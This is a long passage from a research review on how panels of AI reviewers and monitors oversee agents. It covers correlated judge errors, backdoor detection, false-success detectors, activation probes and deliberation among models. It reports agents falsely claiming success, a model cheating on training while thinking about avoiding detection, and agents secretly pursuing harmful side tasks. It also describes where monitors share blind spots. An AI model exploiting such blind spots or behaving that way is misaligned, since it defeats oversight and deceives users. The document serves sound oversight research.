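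Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' regression. An advantage of weaker reviewers is therefore that they probably have fewer mistakes in common than strong reviewers do, although they make more mistakes overall.

In training, across 12 pairings of a small supervisor model with a larger student, the student gained more from the supervisor's labels on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike. All of these results are correlations. To prove that similarity makes a judge favour a model, researchers would have to make the model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

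### Why agreement cannot certify itself

In real use there is no answer key, so it is tempting to treat agreement among reviewers as proof that they are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine when this fails. They define false agreement as two reviewers accepting the same false claim. If the reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

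false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Together, they will both accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one reviewer with an equally accurate but less similar model, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's error rate to 10% while keeping the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%.

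Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller than in the example, with false agreement at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Choosing reviewers from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

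The paper also proves that votes alone can't reveal all shared errors, though they can reveal some. For example, two reviewers might judge pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both reviewers accept both claims, we know without an answer key that they share an error, because each has accepted the false claim.

Suppose the reviewers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their votes look the same as on a pair they judged correctly. No calculation based only on the votes can distinguish these shared errors from correct agreement unless it assumes something about the truth or about how the reviewers err.

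Models can share many errors that their contradictions don't reveal. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, and on three datasets between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions were enough to prove only 2% to 11% of these claims false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, fewer than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false. Training reviewers to be consistent would make checking for contradictions less useful, because they would contradict themselves less often while still sharing errors.

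Labelled cases help to find shared errors, but mainly when they resemble the work under review. A detector trained to find shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.64 on new kinds. A more accurate classifier of true and false claims reached 0.90 on familiar data without being trained specifically on shared errors. This is a problem for a panel of weak reviewers, because it suggests that the best way to find their shared errors is to use a better reviewer.

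Agreement is some evidence of correctness, but not very strong evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to difficult science questions. On most questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a small comparison of models from different companies, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong answer on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

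### Why the models fail together

The models may share some errors only because the answer key is wrong or ambiguous and they are right. This accounts for some of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the human labellers had chosen the supposedly correct answer. But even without those 22, all nine judges would have been wrong together far more often than independent judges would. Fortuna and Bertalanič identified 5.5% of their questions as having suspect answers, and removing them changed the error common to the models by only 5.3%. Of Kohli's four datasets, the correlation was highest on RewardBench, which has clear-cut answers.

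Items that are hard for people are not the main cause of the correlation between judges' errors. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. If difficulty for people explained the correlation, it should have persisted after the shuffle, but it dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes. However, an item can be easy for people and still mislead every model.

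Question difficulty also affects CAPA. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* points out that the formula assumes a model is equally likely to err on every question. Suppose two models are always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest, where they err independently. The only thing they have in common is which questions are hard for them, yet their CAPA score is about 0.15. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why better models are more alike. But it makes individual scores harder to interpret.

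*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and lists training data, training methods and similar architectures as possible reasons. However, forecasting exaggerates the models' lack of independence, because if an event that every model considered likely doesn't happen, all of them err in the same direction, even if they reached their forecasts in completely different ways.

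There are some hints that training methods matter. Goel and colleagues found that better models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, a different architecture, did not appear to reduce the similarity much. In Kohli's experiment, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46. Whether judges came from the same company made surprisingly little difference. Two judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, but the highest figure, 0.60, was for Claude and Gemini. None of these studies varied only the training data, so they can't separate the effect of data from that of method.

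What to do about shared errors depends on their cause. If models share habits because of how developers train them, a differently trained reviewer could help. If the evidence is misleading, new evidence, such as the result of running the code, would help more.

### Better than the average member, but rarely the best

Defenders of panels usually point out that a panel still does better than its average member. On MNLI, Kohli's average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%. This helps somebody who doesn't know which judge to trust, especially as the best judge varies by dataset. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench.

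Panels usually do no better than their best member, though, and often do worse. Kohli's panel beat its best judge on only one of four datasets, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Chen tried all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority was 10 points less accurate than the best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers hired the best candidates when they used the newest models, which were more accurate but also more correlated than a random selection of models.

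Some panels do beat their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI to label products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Chen found that when models were similarly accurate, combining three different ones beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. A low number of effective votes therefore doesn't rule out a gain, particularly when no member is much weaker than the rest. Comparing a panel with its best member is also slightly unfair to the panel, because researchers usually identify that member after seeing the correct answers. But a developer with enough known cases to set the panel's threshold can also use them to find a good single reviewer.

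These comparisons measure the accuracy of the final answer, but a review panel can also use disagreement to decide what people should check. In Kohli's MNLI figures, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, including 251 of the 280 that the majority got wrong. Escalating every disagreement would have exposed 90% of the majority's errors, but people would have had to check about two thirds of the items and would still have missed the 29 errors on which the judges were unanimous.

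## Should reviewers be chosen for skill, difference or specialisation?

If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, one possible remedy is to pick reviewers that disagree with each other. Jha tested this with 24 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, from nine lineages (groups of models with the same original training, such as Qwen or Gemma). Each reviewer scored the same 1,375 solutions to programming problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model than any of the reviewers, had planted a backdoor in 172 of the solutions.

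On the partial AUC scale, where guessing scores 0.05, the reviewers ranged from 0.028 to 0.803. Size predicted skill poorly. OLMo-2-32B, the largest model, scored only 0.166. Skilled reviewers also agreed with each other more. The average correlation between two reviewers' scores on the sabotaged code was 0.04 in the least skilled quarter of pairs and 0.29 in the most skilled quarter.

Part of this pattern arises because noisy scores correlate weakly with anything, but most of it remained after Jha adjusted for the spread of each reviewer's scores. Good reviewers seem to agree more than weak ones because they find the same real backdoors, while weak reviewers make different mistakes. A panel can therefore look diverse when its members are mostly guessing.

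### Why low agreement is a poor guide

Designers can build a diverse panel by minimising the average correlation between its members' scores. To find out why this works badly, Jha split the correlation into two parts. Let d(i) be the detectability of backdoor i, which is high if most reviewers notice it. Reviewer m's score is then

s_m(i) = a_m d(i) + e_m(i)

where a_m is how closely the reviewer tracks detectability and e_m(i) is the reviewer's own error. If all scores are on a common scale and the errors are unrelated to detectability, two reviewers m and n agree to the extent of

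agreement = a_m a_n + shared error

Two good reviewers with a = 0.7 and no shared error have an agreement of 0.49, while two poor reviewers with a = 0.1 and a shared error of 0.3 have an agreement of only 0.31. A designer looking for low agreement would choose the poor pair, even though they are worse at the task and share more errors.

Jha estimated detectability from the average score of all the other reviewers, which works only if some of them are competent. For each of the 276 pairs of reviewers, Jha then calculated the gain from averaging their scores over using the better reviewer alone. Shared signal had a rank correlation of −0.25 with this gain, and shared error +0.26. Total agreement is the sum of the two, so these opposite correlations nearly cancelled, and its own correlation with the gain was 0.05. The pattern was similar in seven of eight overlapping evaluations.

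The positive sign for shared error is surprising, since shared errors should hurt a panel. This may be because each pair is compared with its better member. A near copy of that member can't lower the average much, but a very different and weaker partner can. Jha doesn't explain what causes either sign, and claims only that total agreement is nearly useless for predicting the gain.

Mixing lineages didn't measurably help either. Jha kept one reviewer fixed and varied its partner among models of similar skill. Pairs from different lineages had a partial AUC 0.008 lower on average than pairs from the same lineage. That is about the effect of missing one more backdoor, and well within chance. An earlier analysis of 22 models found that reviewers from the same lineage agreed significantly more with each other. Adding two models made that difference insignificant, largely because one was a competent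 reviewer from a lineage whose other reviewers were all weak. The experiment had only one to six models per lineage, so it could have missed a small benefit.

### One good reviewer against a chosen panel

Jha also checked whether a designer could use agreement to choose a good panel in advance. The selection rule gave each panel a score of

skill − w × agreement

where a higher w puts more emphasis on diversity. Jha chose panels using one set of backdoors and tested them on another set, which six different models had written.

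| Choice of reviewers | Partial AUC on the new set |
|---|---|
| Best single reviewer | 0.733 |
| Three chosen for skill alone (w = 0) | 0.723 |
| Three chosen for skill and low agreement (w = 4) | 0.440 |
| Three chosen for low agreement alone | 0.068 |

The three reviewers chosen for skill performed about as well as the best single reviewer, but the panel needs three models instead of one. Weights up to 1 made no difference. Penalising only shared error lowered the result to 0.646 at a weight of 1, although it seems the natural fix.

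These results appear to contradict the experiment that supplied the data, in which Koran and colleagues (2026) built twelve reviewers from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompts and fine-tuning. Nearly 95% of their varied panels of five beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. When Jha gave six different prompts to one small model, the best panel scored 0.226, 52% better than the standard prompt's 0.149. But the best of the six prompts scored 0.228 on its own, so a designer could have got the panel's whole benefit by finding one good prompt.

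Jha's single-author study tested only one kind of task, and reviewers judged each piece of code in a single step. In a long agent transcript, reviewers might overlook different passages, so a second reader could be more useful. The models that developers use as reviewers are also stronger than any in this pool. The panels averaged their members' scores, so two unconcerned reviewers could dilute one reviewer's alarm. Under an "any flag" rule, where one reviewer's flag is enough, a reviewer that is mediocre overall but notices one unusual kind of backdoor would count for more.

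### A detector for a single fault

Specialisation can also make a reviewer different without making it weaker at its own job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

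The main data were 9,876 recordings of simulated customer service by agents from eight model families. Agents failed in 1,730 of them, and 616 of those failures were false successes. Advani asked five general models to judge whether the agent had completed the task, using five different prompts. The best result, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, was an AUROC of 0.64. A far simpler detector counted words and pairs of words in the agent's closing message and passed the counts to a set of decision trees trained on cases with known outcomes. It reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

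When each flagged 10% of cases, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Across the flag rates tested, the detector found roughly four to eight times as many. The results aren't quite comparable, though. Half of the detector's flags were correct, as were 58% of the judge's, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test cases but around 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would have found only 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of cases.

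Converting the figures to false alarm rates removes this problem, and the detector still performs much better. It found 72% of false successes at a false alarm rate of about 5%, while the judge found 13% at about 8%. However, the 72% is probably optimistic for unfamiliar work. A detector that good would have an AUROC of around 0.9, which is closer to the detector's result on a random sample of cases (0.94) than to its result on new tasks (0.83).

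The judges did badly because they treated confident language as evidence of success. They even rated false successes as more complete than cases in which the agent admitted failure. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full specification of each task didn't help, so missing information about the task was not the main problem. Advani found a similar weakness in a second benchmark, where the judges saw only the agent's commands and treated long, complicated sequences as a sign of completion. The detector learned to flag agents that had read plenty of data without changing anything, and scored 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge.

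A narrow detector has to be retrained for each new setting. Moving Advani's detectors between airline and retail customer service reduced their AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, a simple version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Combining the detector with the best judge raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

A fast, narrow detector doesn't necessarily work. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested fixed rules that stopped an agent after repeated tool errors, or if its answer contained a number that none of its tools had returned. The rules took a few millionths of a second to run. In one test, they stopped the agent on 186 tasks. The agent had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly when it ran without the rules, which is fewer than the about 130 wrong answers expected in 186 tasks picked at random.

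### When specialists miss the same things

A reviewer can have a specialised design and still share the blind spots of general models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, at grading essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

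The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But the two kinds of judge often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, where independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these errors are debatable, because when several people had graded an item that Jev got wrong, they had usually disagreed. But the language models also repeated Jev's errors on items where the graders were unanimous.

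Shared errors limit how much a cheap first stage can improve accuracy. In a cascade, the decision model's confident verdicts stand and the language model decides the rest. A cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model is confidently right on cases the language model would get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found few such cases for Jev. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the thresholds, the cascades with inexpensive language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Those cascades did cut costs by more than half on most of the benchmarks.

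The decision models specialise in questions with fixed options, on almost any subject, while Advani's detectors specialise in finding a particular fault. The detectors learned from labels that mostly reflected what had happened in a database, which may explain why they avoided the judges' mistake of trusting confident language. This is only a guess, because no experiment has trained the same model in both ways, but it is a reason to ask where a specialist's training labels came from. If another language model supplied them, the specialist could easily learn that model's mistakes too.

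The same problem can arise between a reviewer and the system it protects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors that screen requests to a chatbot, Gemma-4-31B. Four read the text of the request and three read the chatbot's internal activity. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in several versions with the same intent. The chatbot refused some versions and answered others.

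Catching a request that the chatbot would refuse anyway adds nothing, so Karne measured the monitors separately on the requests the chatbot answered. In the set of versions that the chatbot answered most often, the monitors caught between 4% and 55% of answered requests. Each monitor caught refused requests at 1.1 to 6.4 times the rate it caught answered ones. The chatbot and the monitors relied on the same surface feature of the wording, so they tended to miss the same requests.

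Adding monitors helped little. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the chatbot refused in their plainest form but answered in another. The best pair missed 108 when a flag from either monitor was enough to count a request as caught. But the pair raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%, and at that rate the best monitor alone missed only 116. When Karne held the total false alarm rate at 1%, no pair using the either-flag rule beat the best monitor, and all seven monitors together did worse, missing 184.

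Retraining one monitor was much more effective. Karne trained a text classifier on varied versions of 450 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones. The classifier then caught 89% of new harmful requests that the chatbot answered, up from 24%, and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless requests. Without the harmless versions in training, it learned to treat a style of wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless requests in that style. These were single requests to a chatbot, which are much simpler than an agent's actions, but training on what the existing system lets through should also work for agents.

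### Reviewers that read internal activity

All reviewers that read text depend on what the agent writes or does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, warns that this evidence may get worse because more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reviewer that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, might still detect such thinking.

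Activation probes need the least computation of any reviewers of this kind, because they reuse numbers the agent has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which can serve as the first stage of a cascade. Probes must be trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid this training by picking out individual neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons detected harm better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

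Other tools translate internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one to describe a set of activations in writing and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction requires a more informative description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic also describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the tool showed that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

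A reviewer of text could easily have missed both. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Explaining completely how a model works has proved difficult, and the team has turned to methods that could improve safety within 18 months.

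In Karne's results, the monitors that read the chatbot's activations missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, while three of the four text classifiers missed fewer. The harm signal in the activations was weaker for the requests that the chatbot went on to answer, so monitors reading that signal missed them too. Such monitors should therefore be most useful when the agent's activations contain something that it doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. They are less promising when the activations don't indicate that anything is wrong.

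They are also closely tied to the agent. Both halves of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool start as copies of the model they explain. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, go further and have Claude assess each of its own conversations for misuse by the user. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A self-reviewer is not independent of the agent, but it becomes more capable whenever the agent does. It is much better suited to finding harmful users than to finding misconduct by the agent, because a search for misconduct would rely on the agent to report on itself honestly.

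A reviewer could also specialise in a single agent. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a model on a large collection of experiments on one AI system, so that the model can answer questions such as whether that system is gaming its tests. This is a research plan that has not yet produced such a model.

### How to spend the next unit of budget

Improving a single reviewer is usually the best place to start. In Jha's experiment, changing the prompt alone raised one small model's score from 0.069 to 0.228, and choosing a better model raised the score to as high as 0.803. No choice of partners for a weak reviewer produced a comparable gain. But a developer who won't trust a stronger model to review the agent may already be using the best reviewer available, and then has to find another way to improve the review.

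A second reviewer is useful if it catches bad actions that the first one misses. Suppose reviewer A catches 80 of 100 known bad actions. Reviewer B catches 82, including 4 of the 20 that A missed. Reviewer C catches only 30, but these include 12 of A's 20 misses. If all three raise equally few false alarms, B is slightly better than A on its own and much better than C. But C is a much better partner for A under the "any flag" rule, because A and C together catch 92 while A and B catch 84. Overall skill and average agreement would not reliably identify C as the better partner, so the developer has to count how many of A's misses each candidate catches. The comparison must also hold the panel's total false alarm rate fixed, as Karne did, or the effect of a looser threshold will look like a benefit of combining reviewers.

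Training a narrow detector is likely to be a better use of resources than adding another general judge if the missed cases share a recognisable fault and the developer can find out what happened in enough of them. The detector can run on every action and send its flags to the existing reviewer. It will need fresh examples when the agent moves to a different kind of work.

When every reviewer misses the same cases, the remaining option is to gather new evidence. In the airline and retail tasks that Advani studied, nearly half of all failures were false successes. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. Telecom was the only setting with such a check and differed in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole difference. But anyone with database access can look up whether a promised refund exists, and the answer doesn't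 depend on how convincingly the agent describes it.

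## Should the reviewers confer or judge separately?

The panels described so far combine votes that the reviewers cast separately. Reviewers could instead discuss a case before deciding. A reviewer that noticed a suspicious command could then point it out to the others, but a confident reviewer could also persuade the rest that the command is harmless. Research on people gives some support to both possibilities. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites some studies in which social influence led people to follow the herd and others in which it improved their joint estimates.

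Discussion helps if correct reviewers are more persuasive than mistaken ones. Suppose again that three independent reviewers each flag 90% of bad actions, so their majority vote catches 972 in 1,000. Exactly two reviewers flag 243 of those 972, and exactly one flags another 27, which the vote misses. If a lone reviewer always gives in to the other two, discussion produces the same 972. If a lone correct reviewer persuades the others in 20 of the 27 cases, the panel catches 992. But if the one reviewer who saw nothing wrong persuades the other two to withdraw their flags in a tenth of the 243 cases, the panel loses about 24, more than the 20 it gained. Discussion can do little about a fault that nobody noticed, and correlated errors make such faults more common.

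### Three small models in a chat room

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues formed groups of three inexpensive models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. The three then entered a simulated chat room with instructions to try to reach a consensus. They posted messages of about seven words in random order for up to ten rounds, and saw each other's views only through those messages. In most experiments, each model then answered privately again.

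In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph. In another, they rated papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had selected half of them for oral presentation and rejected the other half. In a third, they rated how suspicious an agent's behaviour was in 50 transcripts of office work. In 25 of these, the agent secretly pursued a harmful side task while displaying innocent-looking reasoning.

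The researchers compared each group's consensus with the average of its members' first answers. They expressed the gain as an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = average improvement / standard deviation of the improvements

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Task | Cases | Gain for three different models (d) | Gain for three copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating disks | 14 photographs | 0.40 | None significant |
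| Rating papers | 100 papers (20 for copies) | 0.25 | None significant |
| Judging transcripts | 25 bad transcripts | 0.30 | Not tested |

The transcript result is the most relevant to oversight, but it comes from a small sample. The gain was measured only on the 25 bad transcripts, because the models already gave the harmless ones low scores. If the improvements followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.30 would mean that discussion helped about 62% of groups and hurt the rest. Averaged over the six groups that judged each transcript, discussion improved the result on 19 of the 25, with an effect size of 0.90. This effect size is probably higher mainly because averaging removes much of the random variation. Discussion didn't make the models more suspicious of everything, since the highest average score on any harmless transcript was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 for the consensus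 afterward.

The gain also doesn't show how many more bad actions a panel would catch. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the squared distance between a rating and the truth. The score improves when suspicion of a bad transcript rises from 6 to 8 out of 10, even if the panel would have flagged it at 6.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that letting models talk is "worth more than aggregating them more cleverly", but they compared discussion only with averaging. On a bad transcript, the highest of three scores is always at least as close to the truth as the average. Taking the highest score is risky when reviewers raise many false alarms, but here no model gave any harmless transcript more than 5 out of 10. Taking the highest score might therefore have worked as well as discussion, or better.

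Copies of one model gained nothing from talking to each other in either task the researchers tested. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that teams of ten copies of a small model did better on difficult problems when each copy corrected its own work alone than when the copies debated without guidance.

Some of the gain in mixed groups may come from weaker models following a stronger one. Gemini's answers, averaged without discussion, were more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus on the disks, and Claude's were more accurate on the papers. On the transcripts, Claude was again the most accurate model and Gemini the least, though Claude's lead over the mixed groups was not significant. Discussion is therefore most useful when you can't tell in advance which model will be best.

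### Eight models that moved together

Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested discussion on a much larger scale and got a less encouraging result. They ran panels of up to eight models from different families through conference review for 1,404 machine-learning papers. The models wrote independent reviews, considered the authors' replies and discussed the paper. An area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reports, then made a decision. The researchers compared each stage with records of what human reviewers had done.

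Each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as other people did, but all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. This measure differs from the effective number of votes because human reviewers share errors too. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

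According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses, and discouraging conformity. None of them restored independent judgment while improving the panel's scores.

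### Why the results differ

The two studies partly measure different things. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested whether three models do better after talking than before, while the figure of 2.4 to 3.0 comes from comparing a panel with people. A panel could improve on its own average and still be worth only three human reviewers. But this difference doesn't explain why discussion brought ratings closer to the conference's verdicts in one study and no closer to human ratings in the other.

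The choice of papers may explain some of the difference. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared oral presentations with rejected papers, which left out most of the borderline cases, where a persuasive argument could easily lead a panel either way. Their models also exchanged very short messages, while Wei and colleagues' models read whole reviews, which might influence a reader more. Nobody has varied only the form of the exchange, so this remains a guess.

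The small models almost always conformed, so conformity alone doesn't explain why the studies' results differ. On the bad transcripts, 417 of the 447 private ratings they gave after the discussion matched the group's consensus exactly. Conforming helped them because the consensus was usually better than their first answers.

Human judgment is also a noisy standard for papers. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that about half of the papers accepted by one committee were not accepted by the other. This matters for the correlation that Wei and colleagues found, because if eight models all judged a paper correctly and the human reviewers were wrong, the models would appear to share an error. King and Worthington (2026) give a reason to take that possibility seriously. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer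 Reviews at Their Best*, they found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, though they compared individual reviews rather than panels.

The missed weaknesses are harder to explain this way, although the main measure gave the models no credit for problems that only they had found. With agent transcripts, researchers can know whether an agent was given a harmful side task. The transcript experiment is therefore relevant to a review panel despite its small size, but 25 bad cases from one type of office work can't show that discussion helps in general.

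### When nobody checks the whole

Even well-meaning groups can also suffer from diffusion of responsibility, in which members fail to prevent a harm that each would have prevented alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem. In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a set limit, but it couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

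Agents worked either alone or in teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, on a second task, which was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation.

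The coders tended to stay within their assigned parts. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across the models, the researchers estimated the gap at 24 points, which fell to about four once they accounted for those three behaviours.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task.

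Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. This combination was also the most reliable on the recommender task, where the safety lead alone was less consistent.

These teams were building software, and no team mixed different models, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a review panel. The mechanism plausibly does, especially if a panel divides a long transcript among its members. One reviewer might see an agent copy a file of passwords for a legitimate backup, while another sees it upload an archive to an outside server. Each step could look acceptable alone, and only someone assigned to read both would see the theft.

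### Ways to organise the discussion

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes two existing systems of AI judges. SE-Jury collects independent verdicts and combines them without discussion. In CodeVisionary, each agent first writes its own report and score, and then the agents negotiate a consensus. CodeVisionary's design can preserve the benefits of independent judging if it stores the original scores before the negotiation starts.

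Those sealed first votes matter because discussion removes the disagreement a panel would use to decide what to escalate. In the chat-room experiment, asking the models again after the discussion would have revealed almost none of that disagreement. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), on selecting papers for literature reviews, argues that a second model is useful only to flag disagreements or to include a paper if either model would. Both uses require separate votes.

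A panel can also save money by discussing only the cases where the first votes differ. In the chat-room experiment, each model received the entire case again every time it spoke. That was affordable for transcripts of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues warn that it could become too expensive for the much longer records of newer agents.

Reviewers should share the evidence behind their scores as well as the scores. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models reviewed papers containing five planted numbers that contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but their scores barely fell. A panel that shared only scores would have lost most of that information. In the disk task, models that saw only each other's estimates improved, but those that could talk improved more. However, there is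 a case for keeping messages short and specific, because open-ended discussion gives reviewers more room to collude.

A chair can take responsibility for the whole case, as the safety lead did for the sepsis program. But a chair who reads only the reviewers' reports will miss whatever they leave out. Newsroom America reports a test in which nine AI models acted as chairs for Wei and colleagues' papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had used them to make its decision. Even so, a chair of a review panel should read the agent's actions as well as the reports, and should be able to order a test or stop the action.

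The chair can still be wrong, and a recorded dissent preserves what the panel overlooked. In the earlier example, an agent removed a check for corrupted records, and three reviewers scored the change at 20, 35 and 90. If they discussed it and settled on 30, below the threshold of 40, the final score alone would let the change through. If the panel also keeps the score of 90 and the reason for it, the change can go to a person unless somebody has confirmed that the check was unnecessary.

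Escalating every such dissent would amount to the "any flag" rule, with its extra false alarms, so it makes most sense for actions that could do serious damage. Researchers could test it with little extra work using Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' first-round ratings. For any threshold, they could count how many of the 25 bad transcripts at least one model flagged before the discussion, and how many of those flags the consensus dropped.

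## How reliable are AI reviewers on the work of real agents?

If every dissent is sent to a person, the time spent per bad action found depends mainly on how rare bad actions are. If 100 of 100,000 actions are bad, a reviewer with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 90 of the bad actions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 180 hours to check them all, or two hours for each bad action found.

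The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is real = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [detection rate / false alarm rate]

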